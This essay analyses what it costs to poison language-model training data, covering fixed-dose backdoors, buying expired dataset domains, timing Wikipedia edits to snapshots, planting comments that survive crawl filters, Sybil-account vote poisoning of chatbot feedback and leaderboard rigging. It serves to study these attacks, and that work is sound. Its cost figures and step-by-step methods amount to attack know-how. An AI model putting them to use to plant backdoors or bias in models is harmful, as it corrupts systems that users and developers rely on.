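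There are two reasons to discount those numbers somewhat. A success rate of 92.7% over 32 tries could mean a rate as low as 8% on a single try. The poison also made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or about 240 times as much as Souly's 250 documents contained. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly's documents. But an attacker who relies on the backdoor for income needs it to work more consistently than that.

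### Why a fixed dose makes large models cheap targets

If an attack needed to poison a fixed share *r* of a training set of *D* documents, the dose would be *rD*, and the cost of placing it, *c* times *rD*/*a*, would grow with the size of the dataset. Larger models would then be better protected, because developers train them on more data. If the dose is instead a constant *n*, the size of the dataset doesn't affect the cost. Poisoning a model with 100 million users then costs no more than poisoning one with a thousand, and the monthly gain can be far higher.

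For a big model, the attack costs far more if the dose must grow with the training set. With 15 trillion training tokens, matching the 0.0035% that sufficed for the smallest of the 72 models would take about 312,000 documents. Under the other base-case assumptions ($1 per placement and a 10% admission rate), placing them would cost $3.1 million, and the attacker would need to earn over $1 million a month to break even. With a constant dose of 250 documents, the break-even value stays at the base case's $2,500 a month.

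A larger dataset may even make poisoning easier, because it includes more of the web and so gives the attacker more places to plant content. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow. However, their largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, so the calculation for 15 trillion assumes that the amount of poisoned data needed stays constant over a further 58-fold increase.

### When the percentage matters

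An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general faces a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared language models that differed only in the share ε of corrupted tokens in their training data. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where the exponent *a* (unrelated to the admission rate) was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training.

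The simplest theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2. Training on clean data leaves the weights at a minimum of the error, where a small step in any direction barely changes it. Poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the error rises with the square of that distance, so using a tenth as much poison would reduce the damage to a hundredth.

To explain why real models depart from this, Halder and colleagues built a simplified learning problem that they could solve exactly. The learner estimates many unknown quantities, and each example carries information about only one of them. The chance that an example exceeds size *t* is *t*^(−*q*), so a few examples are much larger than the rest. The learner reduces any example above a maximum size to that size. This limits the poison's influence but also loses information from clean examples, so the best maximum size balances the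 two effects.

With the best cut, the damage is proportional to ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)) if each unknown quantity has only a handful of honest examples, and to ε^(2−2/*q*) if each has plenty. For *q* = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so reducing ε to a hundredth of its value reduces the damage to a tenth when honest data is scarce and to a hundredth when it is plentiful. When honest data is scarce, a single poisoned example can ruin the estimate of one quantity, and ε only determines how many estimates are ruined, whereas plentiful honest examples dilute every poisoned one.

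In both cases the damage depends on a percentage. This doesn't contradict the constant dose finding, because the theory is about general quality, not backdoors. The point about scarcity suggests why backdoors behave differently. A meaningless trigger hardly ever occurs in honest text, so adding more honest text doesn't add examples that contradict the planted behaviour. Success probably depends on the number of poisoned examples when the trigger appears only in them, and on their percentage when they compete with honest data. That percentage is probably the poison's share of the text on the same subject, rather than of the whole dataset.

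Medical misinformation has to compete with accurate text in the training data. In a study that NYU Langone says appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues replaced part of a training set with false articles about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for $5, or a quarter of a cent each. The harmful content appeared in answers to ordinary questions, without a special trigger, so it is more useful to most attackers than gibberish.

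Reducing the dose weakened this attack surprisingly little. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 10% of answers were harmful when 0.01% of the data was misinformation, and still over 7% at 0.001%, though some of those answers would have been harmful without any poison. The researchers also estimated that attacking a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and less than $100. They multiplied the dose by 20 because the dataset was 20 times as large, which assumes that the attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data. If it depends on the number of articles instead, 2,000 would still be enough. The difference hardly affects the cost of writing the articles, which is $5 for 2,000 and $100 for 40,000. It matters much more for placement, which cost these researchers nothing because they edited the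 training set directly. At $1 per attempted placement and an admission rate of 10%, placing 2,000 articles would cost $20,000 and placing 40,000 would cost $400,000.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that contained a little text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. All the models saw about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same percentage of poison, the largest saw 20 times as much of it as the smallest. The resulting brand preference was roughly as strong at every size, which suggests that the amount of poison is not all that counts, unless the effect had already reached its ceiling. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

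Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor. At the same dose, the share of prompts on which the agent ran the planted command rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the model grew from 0.6 to 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Larger models may thus be cheaper to backdoor but more expensive to bias toward a brand, which is what many commercial attackers would want.

### Buying expired domains

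Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would get poisoned data in and what it would cost. They began with image datasets such as LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. The publisher doesn't supply the images, so everyone who wants to train on them has to download them from those addresses. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one can choose which images later downloaders receive from it, but can't change the captions.

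For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought domains that hosted 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. The price rises once the domains with the lowest price per image are taken. A budget of $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%, so the next 160,000 images would have cost up to 0.6 cents each. For the ten datasets in the study, the researchers estimated that $1,000 could buy 0.02% to 0.79% of the images. A table in the revised paper, which adds three newer datasets, gives a range of 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were generally cheaper to poison because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought 0.1% of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year.

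Most real attacks would cost more than these averages, because the attacker needs images with suitable captions. In one test, Carlini and colleagues tried to make an image model mistake a particular picture for something else, such as an apple. They chose ten targets and replaced 1,000 images for each in their own copy of LAION-400M. The attack worked for six of the ten. Buying the domains for all ten targets would have cost at most $1,000, or up to 10 cents per image and $167 per success. That is still cheap, but it is up to about 67 times the bargain price per image.

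An attacker who buys a domain listed in a dataset can predict unusually well whether the poisoned images will be collected, because everyone who downloads the dataset after the purchase gets them. Copies downloaded earlier are unaffected. To estimate how many downloads an attacker could poison, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 such downloads in six months. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out this attack, and found only a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement.

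The question in Florêncio and Herley's "Where Do All the Attacks Go?" applies here. The attack was cheap and technically simple, but an attacker would not have known which products, if any, used the data from those 800 downloads. Several of the datasets now come with checksums, which let downloaders reject an image that has changed.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The second attack in the same study doesn't require buying anything. Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site, but it regularly publishes snapshots, which are complete copies of all its articles. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. In 2022, the copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach most articles.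 An edit made shortly before then had a fair chance of lasting until the article was copied.

Attackers had only a fair chance of success, because predictions of when articles would be copied were imprecise and volunteers undo malicious edits quickly. About a third of the edits that volunteers undid had lasted more than an hour. Combining these factors, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English Wikipedia snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, mainly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. The researchers based these estimates on the public record of past edits and made no edits themselves.

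An edit costs no money, but the attacker needs labour and accounts. To poison 250 articles at an admission rate of 6.5%, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits around the time of a single snapshot. The estimate ignores account bans and edit limits, which would probably stop such a campaign early. It also assumes only one attempt per article, so it is too low for an attacker who persists with a few neglected pages. The method looks better suited to changing a few specific facts than to inserting hundreds of poisoned articles.

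Wikipedia is also a much smaller part of training data than it used to be. It supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, a language model from 2018. In Dolma 3, a recent open training set, it accounts for 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues. This decline protects newer models only if an attack's success depends on the percentage of training documents that are poisoned rather than the number.

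### What gets through current filters

Most text for pre-training now comes from general crawls of the web, where an attacker can't know which pages will end up in the dataset. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the developers of open models filter it for training. Graf's team used a crawl from late 2025 to estimate how often comments that strangers leave on other people's pages would end up in training data. To avoid harming anyone, they worked on copies and replaced real comments with planted texts of about 37 words.

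Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived Dolma 3's filters for form, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned pages in the training data has to try about 190,000. But moving on from a page that has no comment section costs next to nothing. Once a comment is up, its chance of reaching training is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, and this is the figure that corresponds to the admission rate in the break-even formula. The filters showed little sign of recognizing the poison, since the same pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2% against 5.5%).

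Paying to place content on websites doesn't necessarily get it into training data. Graf and colleagues also tested automatically placed advertisements, which let anyone pay to appear on thousands of websites. The advertisements' content didn't appear in the extracted text, so an attacker would gain nothing by buying them.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, provides a check on the simulations. One of these tools, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A reconstruction of the filters behind FineWeb, another open training set, kept 3.0% of the maze pages that Common Crawl had collected. If the reconstruction is accurate, about one of 36 collected pages should reach the finished dataset. A search of 443 million FineWeb documents from the two crawls that held those 36 pages found exactly one. One page is weak evidence,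 but it shows that a maze page can get past the real filters.

Faulty code gets past filters far more often. The Poison Fountain project supplies such code for feeding to AI crawlers. The filters of StarCoder2, an open programming model, let 93.6% of the project's code through, although 66.5% of the audited samples had defects. These filters look for code that is badly formatted or obviously junk, but they don't run it to see whether it works.

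If each placement costs $1 (an assumption), the three admission rates lead to these bills:

| Planted material | Filters | Admission rate after collection | Cost for a dose of 250 | Cost for a dose of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze pages | FineWeb | 3.0% | $8,333 | $66,667 |
| Comments | Dolma 3 | 4.0% | $6,250 | $50,000 |
| Faulty code | StarCoder2 | 93.6% | $267 | $2,137 |

With a dose of 250 and the other base-case assumptions, the break-even value is $4,444 a month for maze pages, $3,750 for comments and $1,756 for code. The fixed cost of $5,000 makes up nearly all of the cost for code. All three estimates are low because they start from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and an attacker also pays for pages that no crawler visits.

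The row for comments probably understates the attacker's cost the most. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a 37-word comment has about 50 and is surrounded by somebody else's text. 250 comments therefore contain about 12,500 tokens of poison instead of 420,000, and nobody has shown that this is enough for a backdoor. When Graf and colleagues tested brand preferences, their lowest dose was 0.001% of all tokens, or about 10,000 comments for their largest model. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same percentage would take 3 million comments in the training data and 75 million on the web. Even at an assumed one cent each, those would cost $750,000. An attacker promoting a little-known product might need far fewer comments, since they would compete with few honest pages about it.

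Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, which changes what is worth planting. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. So a plausible lie about a product has a good chance of surviving, while gibberish, the behaviour for which the required amount of poison has been measured best, is among the least likely to survive.

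### What outsiders can't measure

The $1 placement cost is a guess. Researchers have found prices for expired domains and for generated text, but not for posting a comment that survives moderation. If automation cut the placement cost to one cent, the admission rate would hardly matter to someone planting a backdoor. Even the 190,000 attempts on random pages would cost $1,900, less than the $2,500 for placement in the base case.

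The largest gap in the evidence is the admission rate of commercial crawls. All the measurements above come from open datasets, whose filters anyone can copy and run. Commercial developers may well use stricter filters, since they have more money and good reasons to spend it on quality. Outsiders can't check this, because they can search only datasets that developers have released, such as FineWeb, where the maze page was found.

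An attacker also has to guess how many placements to make. The published rates run from 3% to 94%, so a dose of 250 could take anywhere from 270 to 8,300 placements. Planning for the worst case adds about $8,000 at $1 per placement, but only $80 at one cent. An attacker with such low costs can plant more copies than needed, provided they aren't too alike.

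## What it costs to poison training on user feedback

An attacker who poisons user feedback needs accounts that look as if they belong to different people, and enough votes to change what the model learns. Unlike planted web pages, which a crawler may never collect, feedback reaches the developer directly because the product records it.

### The attacks on Gmail's spam filter

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from its users, who can report a message as spam or mark one in the spam folder as "not spam". According to Elie Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google, where Bursztein worked on defences against abuse, saw at least four such campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

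These attackers had a direct motive, because the filter kept their emails from reaching customers. During the Storm campaign of 2008, Gmail let through only about seven pharmacy emails in 100,000. If false reports had raised that rate to 1%, about 140 times as many emails would have reached Gmail inboxes, at no extra sending cost. Spammers could also quickly test whether an attack had worked by emailing their own Gmail accounts.

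Bursztein doesn't say what the campaigns cost or whether any of them succeeded. Google evidently kept using feedback despite them, since it later told the Daily Dot that it relied on "machine learning powered by user feedback" to catch spam.

### How votes train a chatbot

Unlike spammers, who write the emails they vote on, chatbot users vote on answers the model has written. They pick the better of two answers or give a single answer a thumbs up or down. Researchers call records of these choices preference data.

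Many developers use preference data to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score *r*. They usually assume that a person prefers answer *y* to answer *z* with probability

$$\Pr(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}},$$

which is known as the Bradley–Terry model, and choose the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose that *h* honest votes favour *z* and *n* planted votes favour *y*. The best fit is then *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*) = ln(*n*/*h*), so *y* gets the higher score only if the planted votes outnumber the honest ones. Where 10,000 honest users have rejected a false answer, the attacker needs more than 10,000 votes. Where nobody else has voted, one might do. (Real reward models also generalize from one question to another, which blurs this rule.)

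Some newer methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains it on ratings of single answers. With either method, a user can reward only what the model already produces.

### What an ordinary user could teach a model

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested an attacker who can only write prompts and vote. The attacker words a request so that the model is about equally likely to give a true or a false answer, then votes for the false one.

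An attempt helps the attacker most, on average, when the model gives the false answer half the time. If the model gives that answer with probability *p*, the attacker can reward it in a share *p* of the attempts. Each reward raises the log-odds of the answer by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, since there is little left to gain once the model nearly always gives it. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. In tests, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two models with 7 billion parameters gave it 47% and 68% of the time, so the attacker can expect to waste up to about half of the attempts.

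To measure how much preference training can teach a model, the researchers first put false answers directly into the training data, which requires privileged access. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper limit on what a user without that access could achieve.

For the ordinary user, they simulated the attacker's conversations and mixed them with feedback from a public dataset. The main experiments used KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned:

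| Planted behaviour | False or insecure option chosen in multiple-choice tests | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Back to normal |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Back to normal |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% insecure |

The multiple-choice results are less impressive than they look. The tests offered two options, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. A score of 51% or 53% could mean the model has become unsure rather than learned the attacker's answer. The 65% came from a version of the attack that added the attacker's target question to the prompt.

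In tests with open-ended answers, which are closer to what a chatbot's users see, the invented animals and the false news had no effect even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The insecure code worked much better. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. If so, an attacker who wants a chatbot to prefer one well-known product over another has a better chance than one who wants to teach it about a new product.

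The training method also mattered. With DPO, the same attack achieved only 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those of KTO, which overstates the similarity. The results do show that the weakness isn't limited to one method, but an attacker who doesn't know which method a developer uses can't count on the stronger effect seen with KTO.

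### Attackers who can write the answers

Developers also train on preference data they didn't collect. One public dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, infers preferences from votes on Reddit, where outsiders can both write the answers and vote on them. Experiments that let the attacker write answers have produced much stronger effects.

In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added poisoned pairs to two such datasets to make a model speak well or badly of a target company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They added 3,500 pairs to the Reddit data (1% of the total) and 2,000 to a smaller dataset (4.6%). The attack worked for 18 of 24 combinations of target and sentiment. With the smaller dataset, every attempt to promote a target made the model praise it in at least 95% of its answers, including answers to unrelated questions. Users and developers would notice this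 at once, so few advertisers would want it.

The same experiments help explain why votes alone can't easily teach a model a new behavior, though they can amplify an existing one. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned both the reward model and the examples of good answers that the language model first learned to imitate. They estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5.3% of its answers.

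Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 language models in *POISONBENCH*. They edited 3% of the preferred answers in a dataset to mention a particular name and added a trigger phrase to the prompts. The average success rate across four names ranged from under 1% to 82% depending on the model, and larger models were not consistently safer. An outside attacker who doesn't know how susceptible the target model is would therefore be very uncertain of success.

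The researchers also varied the poisoned share *r* of the data. For the model Llama 3 8B and the name Tesla, they fitted

$$\ln f = 143\,r - 7.4,$$

where *f* is the frequency of the name in the model's answers. At a share of 3%, the formula gives a 74-fold increase, from 0.06% to about 4.5%. At 0.1%, it gives an increase of only 15%, which nobody would pay for. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their own formula suggests otherwise for small shares. The size of the dataset stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't tell whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters.

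Other attacks have needed a lot of data too. Fendley and colleagues report that Rando and Tramèr needed to poison at least 5% of the preference data to plant a backdoor, which the pair thought might be impractical.

A dishonest annotator, whom the developer pays to compare answers, can choose more cleverly which labels to falsify. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out the smallest number of changes. They assume that the reward model calculates its scores from *k* features of an answer and learns from *N* comparisons, with *N* much larger than *k*. The labels then influence the result only through *k* weighted sums. Let Φ be the table of differences in features between the two answers of each comparison, and ζ₀ a list of the changes in labels that some existing attack would make. Any other list ζ has the same effect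 if it leaves those sums unchanged, so the annotator can look for the cheapest one:

$$\min_{\zeta}\ \lVert \zeta \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi\zeta_0 .$$

A further condition keeps the labels within their possible range. For example, if the original plan changes two labels whose effects cancel out, the solution leaves both unchanged. It can reduce label changes the most when there are many comparisons per feature, as is usual in practice. But the calculation requires the comparisons, their labels and the reward model's features. An insider might have these, whereas an ordinary user sees only their own conversations.

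### What accounts and votes cost

A developer could easily discard hundreds of similar votes from a single account. The attacker therefore needs Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one party runs under the guise of separate users. Most large platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* describes a thriving market in which vendors receive these codes for customers.

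The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of verification prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, verifying a fake American account cost 26 cents on average, a British one 10 cents and a Russian one 8 cents. Global average prices ranged from 8 cents for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. Many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If both vendors charged 26 cents per attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second.

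Even this may be too high for chatbots. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that people generally don't need to verify a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT. OpenAI may ask for a number before someone uses Codex, its coding agent, and doesn't accept internet phone numbers. An attacker who only wants to rate ChatGPT's answers would mainly have to get past whatever other checks OpenAI applies to suspicious accounts.

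Voting also takes some work, because the attacker has to hold a conversation first. Nobody has published a price for this. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which 200 fake comments on a social media post cost about ten euros, or around five cents each. A short chatbot conversation also requires writing a message, and is probably about as easy to automate as a comment.

Research on leaderboards offers a way to put these costs together. Chatbot Arena, the best known, shows users two answers without naming the models that wrote them, asks which is better, and ranks the models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, give the cost of rigging it as

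$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where *N* is the number of actions (conversations or votes) and *m* the number that one account can perform without raising suspicion. The detector is a program that recognizes which model wrote an answer, so that the attacker knows when to vote. It would cost at most $440 to build and was right about 95% of the time.

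Most of the attacker's effort would go into conversations that don't lead to a vote. In simulations with real voting records, moving Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took 696 votes but 45,000 conversations, because the site picks models at random and the attacker has to wait for the right one. Without defences, the conversations would be almost free and the attack would cost little more than the detector. If the site rejected previously used prompts, the attacker would have to retrain the detector for every new one, at about $2.20 per prompt. That would raise the total to $99,000 if every conversation used up a prompt, but only to about $1,500 if just the votes did.

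An attacker needs few votes when rival models have similar scores. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min and colleagues (2025) found that adding hundreds of new votes to a record of 1.7 million could improve a model's rank, especially if the attacker also voted on pairs that didn't include the model. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues could often move a model up two or three places by manipulating under 2% of the votes, or 2,000 out of 100,000. Both teams, like Huang and colleagues, worked on copies of the data, and Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempts.

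A poisoner of chatbot feedback doesn't need a detector, since the product's name is on the page. But this attacker also wastes conversations, whenever the model gives the true answer. One usable vote therefore costs

$$c = \frac{c_{\text{session}}}{p} + \frac{c_{\text{account}}}{m},$$

where *p* is again the chance of getting the false answer. Assume 5 cents per conversation, *p* = 0.47, 29 cents per account and ten votes per account. A vote then costs about 14 cents, of which the account makes up only 3 cents. Suppose also that the developer trains on one rated conversation in ten, so that the admission rate is 10%. Getting 200 votes into training would take 2,000 votes and 200 accounts, and would cost about $270. The fixed cost of $5,000 in the base case would dwarf this, and the break-even value would be $1,757 a month.

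### From 2,000 examples to a production system

That estimate uses the same 200 poisoned votes as the laboratory experiment, where poison made up a tenth of the data. A popular chatbot may collect millions of votes. If the attack's success depends on the share of votes that are poisoned, the attacker would need a million poisoned votes out of 10 million.

Hillel and colleagues have evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They diluted 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, and the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poison. They suspect that most clean feedback concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract the planted answer. Their result agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for fine-tuning on questions and answers. However, the poison made up 1% of the data, and 200 votes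 among 10 million would be a share 500 times smaller. The result also came from a multiple-choice test.

The size of the batches may matter more than the size of the dataset. In each update, the training program averages the adjustments that all the examples in a batch call for, and multiplies the average by the learning rate η. If the *n* poisoned examples all call for the same adjustment *g*, and a batch contains *B* examples, the poison moves the weights in one pass through the data by roughly

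$$\frac{\eta\,n\,g}{B}.$$

This formula doesn't include the total number of examples, which fits the dilution result, but it does include the batch size. Hillel's team used batches of 33. A loop like Cursor's, which can draw on millions of interactions per update cycle, could use far larger ones. With batches of 100,000 (an assumption) and the same learning rate, each vote would have about 1/3,000 of the effect, and the dose would rise from 200 to about 600,000.

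This probably overstates the difficulty, because developers often raise the learning rate when they use larger batches. The dose may also rise less than proportionally. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the dose went up only 4.5-fold. If it responded to batch size in the same way, it would be about 15,000. The table keeps the other assumptions and shows how much depends on this one:

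| Assumed effect of large batches | Dose | Votes cast | Accounts | Cost of votes | Break-even value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | $270 | $1,757 |
| As with the learning rate | 15,000 | 150,000 | 15,000 | $20,300 | $8,400 |
| Fully proportional | 600,000 | 6 million | 600,000 | $812,000 | $272,000 |

The attack in the first row would suit a small business, while the one in the last row would interest only a government or a very large company. The main obstacle to that larger attack might be avoiding detection rather than money. Vendors keep millions of American and British verifications in stock, but 600,000 new accounts focused on the same subject would be hard to hide.

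Honest votes on that subject raise the dose further. If nearly all users reject the planted answer, the attacker has to outvote them, but if users are indifferent, for example between two similar products, their votes split about evenly. With 10,000 such votes, chance typically produces a gap of about 100, and 200 planted votes would tip the balance 98% of the time. The difference in score would be tiny, but training can magnify it. In *Best-of-Venom*, a single round of reinforcement learning doubled the frequency of the planted opinion in most experiments. Baumgärtner and colleagues started with much stronger poison, though, so it is unclear how far a small preference would grow.

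Testing a model before release lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and an attacker can't make up for that by buying more votes. But the usual benchmarks would catch very few attacks. In the privileged-access experiment, the model scored 63.2% on a short test of general knowledge before the attack and 62.9% after it. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their poisoned reward models judged clean answers as accurately as before the poisoning.

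Bursztein recommends more specific checks, such as running the old and new versions on the same traffic and requiring every new version to classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal content correctly. These checks suit a spam filter well because the spammers wanted Gmail to let spam through, and Google tests for that. A chatbot's developer could use the same approach to notice a model that praises Coca-Cola in every answer, but would catch a slight preference for one brand of running shoe only if someone thought to ask the model about running shoes.

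## How repeated retraining changes the attacker's costs

The break-even formula covers one poisoning attempt on one training run. A continually trained system trains again in every update cycle, so the attacker repeatedly gets new chances to inject poison, but training on clean data also weakens the effect of earlier poison. Each release lets the attacker check whether the attack worked and lets the developer correct the problem. A developer who needs a faster fix can restore an earlier copy of the weights.

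New chances are worth most to an attacker who gets quick feedback. The base-case attacker succeeds half the time. One who sees that an attempt has failed can place another 2,500 examples without paying the fixed cost again. If attempts succeed independently of each other, it takes 1/*s* of them on average, and the break-even value becomes

$$v^{*} = \frac{F + c\,n/(a\,s)}{T} = \frac{\$5{,}000 + \$5{,}000}{6} \approx \$1{,}667$$

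a month, a third less than the $2,500 for a single attempt. Retrying helps less if the new pages resemble the ones that failed. Two attempts also take about ten hours in a loop like the one Cursor described for Composer, but a year if the developer retrains every six months.

Quick correction affects the attacker's break-even value more than retrying does. If the developer removes the planted behaviour after one month instead of six, the break-even value rises sixfold, to $10,000 a month. The attacker could then poison the system again, but each further month of income would take two more attempts on average, at a cost of $5,000.

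### Steering a model step by step

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated the poisoning of a data stream as a control problem, like steering a ship in changing winds. At each step *t* an honest example *z*ₜ arrives, and the attacker may replace it with an altered one, *z*′ₜ. The learner then updates its weights θ. The attacker wants to minimize

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\left[\lambda\,H(\theta_t) + K(z_t, z'_t)\right],$$

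where *H* measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and *K* is the cost of altering the example. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the cost, and γ, slightly below one, makes later steps count for less. The bracket is the running cost. In business terms, λ*H* is the income the attacker misses while the model behaves properly, and *K* is the bill for poison.

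In a toy test, the learner had to find the centres of two groups of numbers, at −1 and +1. It started from −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push its estimates out to −3 and +3. The total costs over 500 steps were:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimizes the cost of each step separately | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead and adapts | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

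The adaptive attacker used the data seen so far to predict what would come next, planned a sequence of alterations, carried out only the first, and then planned again. This cut the attacker's cost by 65% compared with doing nothing. Knowing the future data would have cut it by less than 1% more. The step-by-step attacker did badly because it never made large alterations, whose immediate cost exceeds their immediate benefit.

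Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ten real datasets. On several of them, the planners altered the data so heavily in the first 50 rounds that they were worse off than if they had done nothing. After that, they needed only small alterations to hold the model in place. An attack on a data stream thus takes more effort to establish than to maintain.

This attacker knows the learner's update rule, sees its weights after every step and can alter every example. An outsider who poisons a chatbot can only query each released version and gets perhaps a few chances a year to change plans, so adapting would probably save much less than 65%.

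### The price of holding a model in place

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, calculated where such a contest ends. In their model, a "teacher" supplies correct answers and a "student" learns from them batch by batch. The attacker moves each answer a share *m* of the way from the correct value to a false one. With very large batches, a simple linear student settles the same share *m* of the way towards the falsehood. In suitable units, the attacker's running cost is then

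$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C\,m^2,$$

where the first term is the remaining distance to the attacker's goal and *C* is the price of altering answers. The cost is lowest at

$$m = \frac{1}{1+C}.$$

If altering answers costs the attacker nothing (*C* = 0), the student learns the falsehood completely. If *C* = 1, it ends up halfway between the truth and the falsehood. When the student sorts things into two classes and the attacker wants every answer reversed, accuracy drops from 100% to zero as *C* falls below one. A small change in the attacker's costs therefore has a large effect on accuracy near *C* = 1 and hardly any elsewhere.

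Smaller batches help an attacker who applies the same shift to every answer in a batch, because the shift can better suit the particular examples. For batches of *P* examples, Margiotta and colleagues replace *C* with *CP*/(*P* + 2). At *C* = 1, the student moves 75% of the way when examples arrive singly, 55% in batches of ten and 50% in very large batches. Batches of 100 provide nearly all the protection that larger batches offer, but an attacker who adjusts each answer individually avoids it altogether.

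Clean data in the same batch offers better protection. *Attacks on Online Learners* also models an attacker who can alter only a share ρ of each batch. For large batches, this is equivalent to raising the attacker's cost from *C* to *C*/ρ, so controlling 1% of the data makes the cost 100 times as high. If that attacker also can't supply answers more extreme than the false one, the student moves at most 1% of the way toward the false answer. This limit protects against attempts to change how a model describes a well-known brand, but not against backdoors with rare triggers.

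The attacker in this model has to alter every batch indefinitely, because the learner drifts back to the correct answers as soon as the alterations stop. Tests on telling handwritten ones from sevens, and photos of cats from dogs, showed the same collapse in accuracy once the price of altering the data fell below a critical level. None of the learners had any defences.

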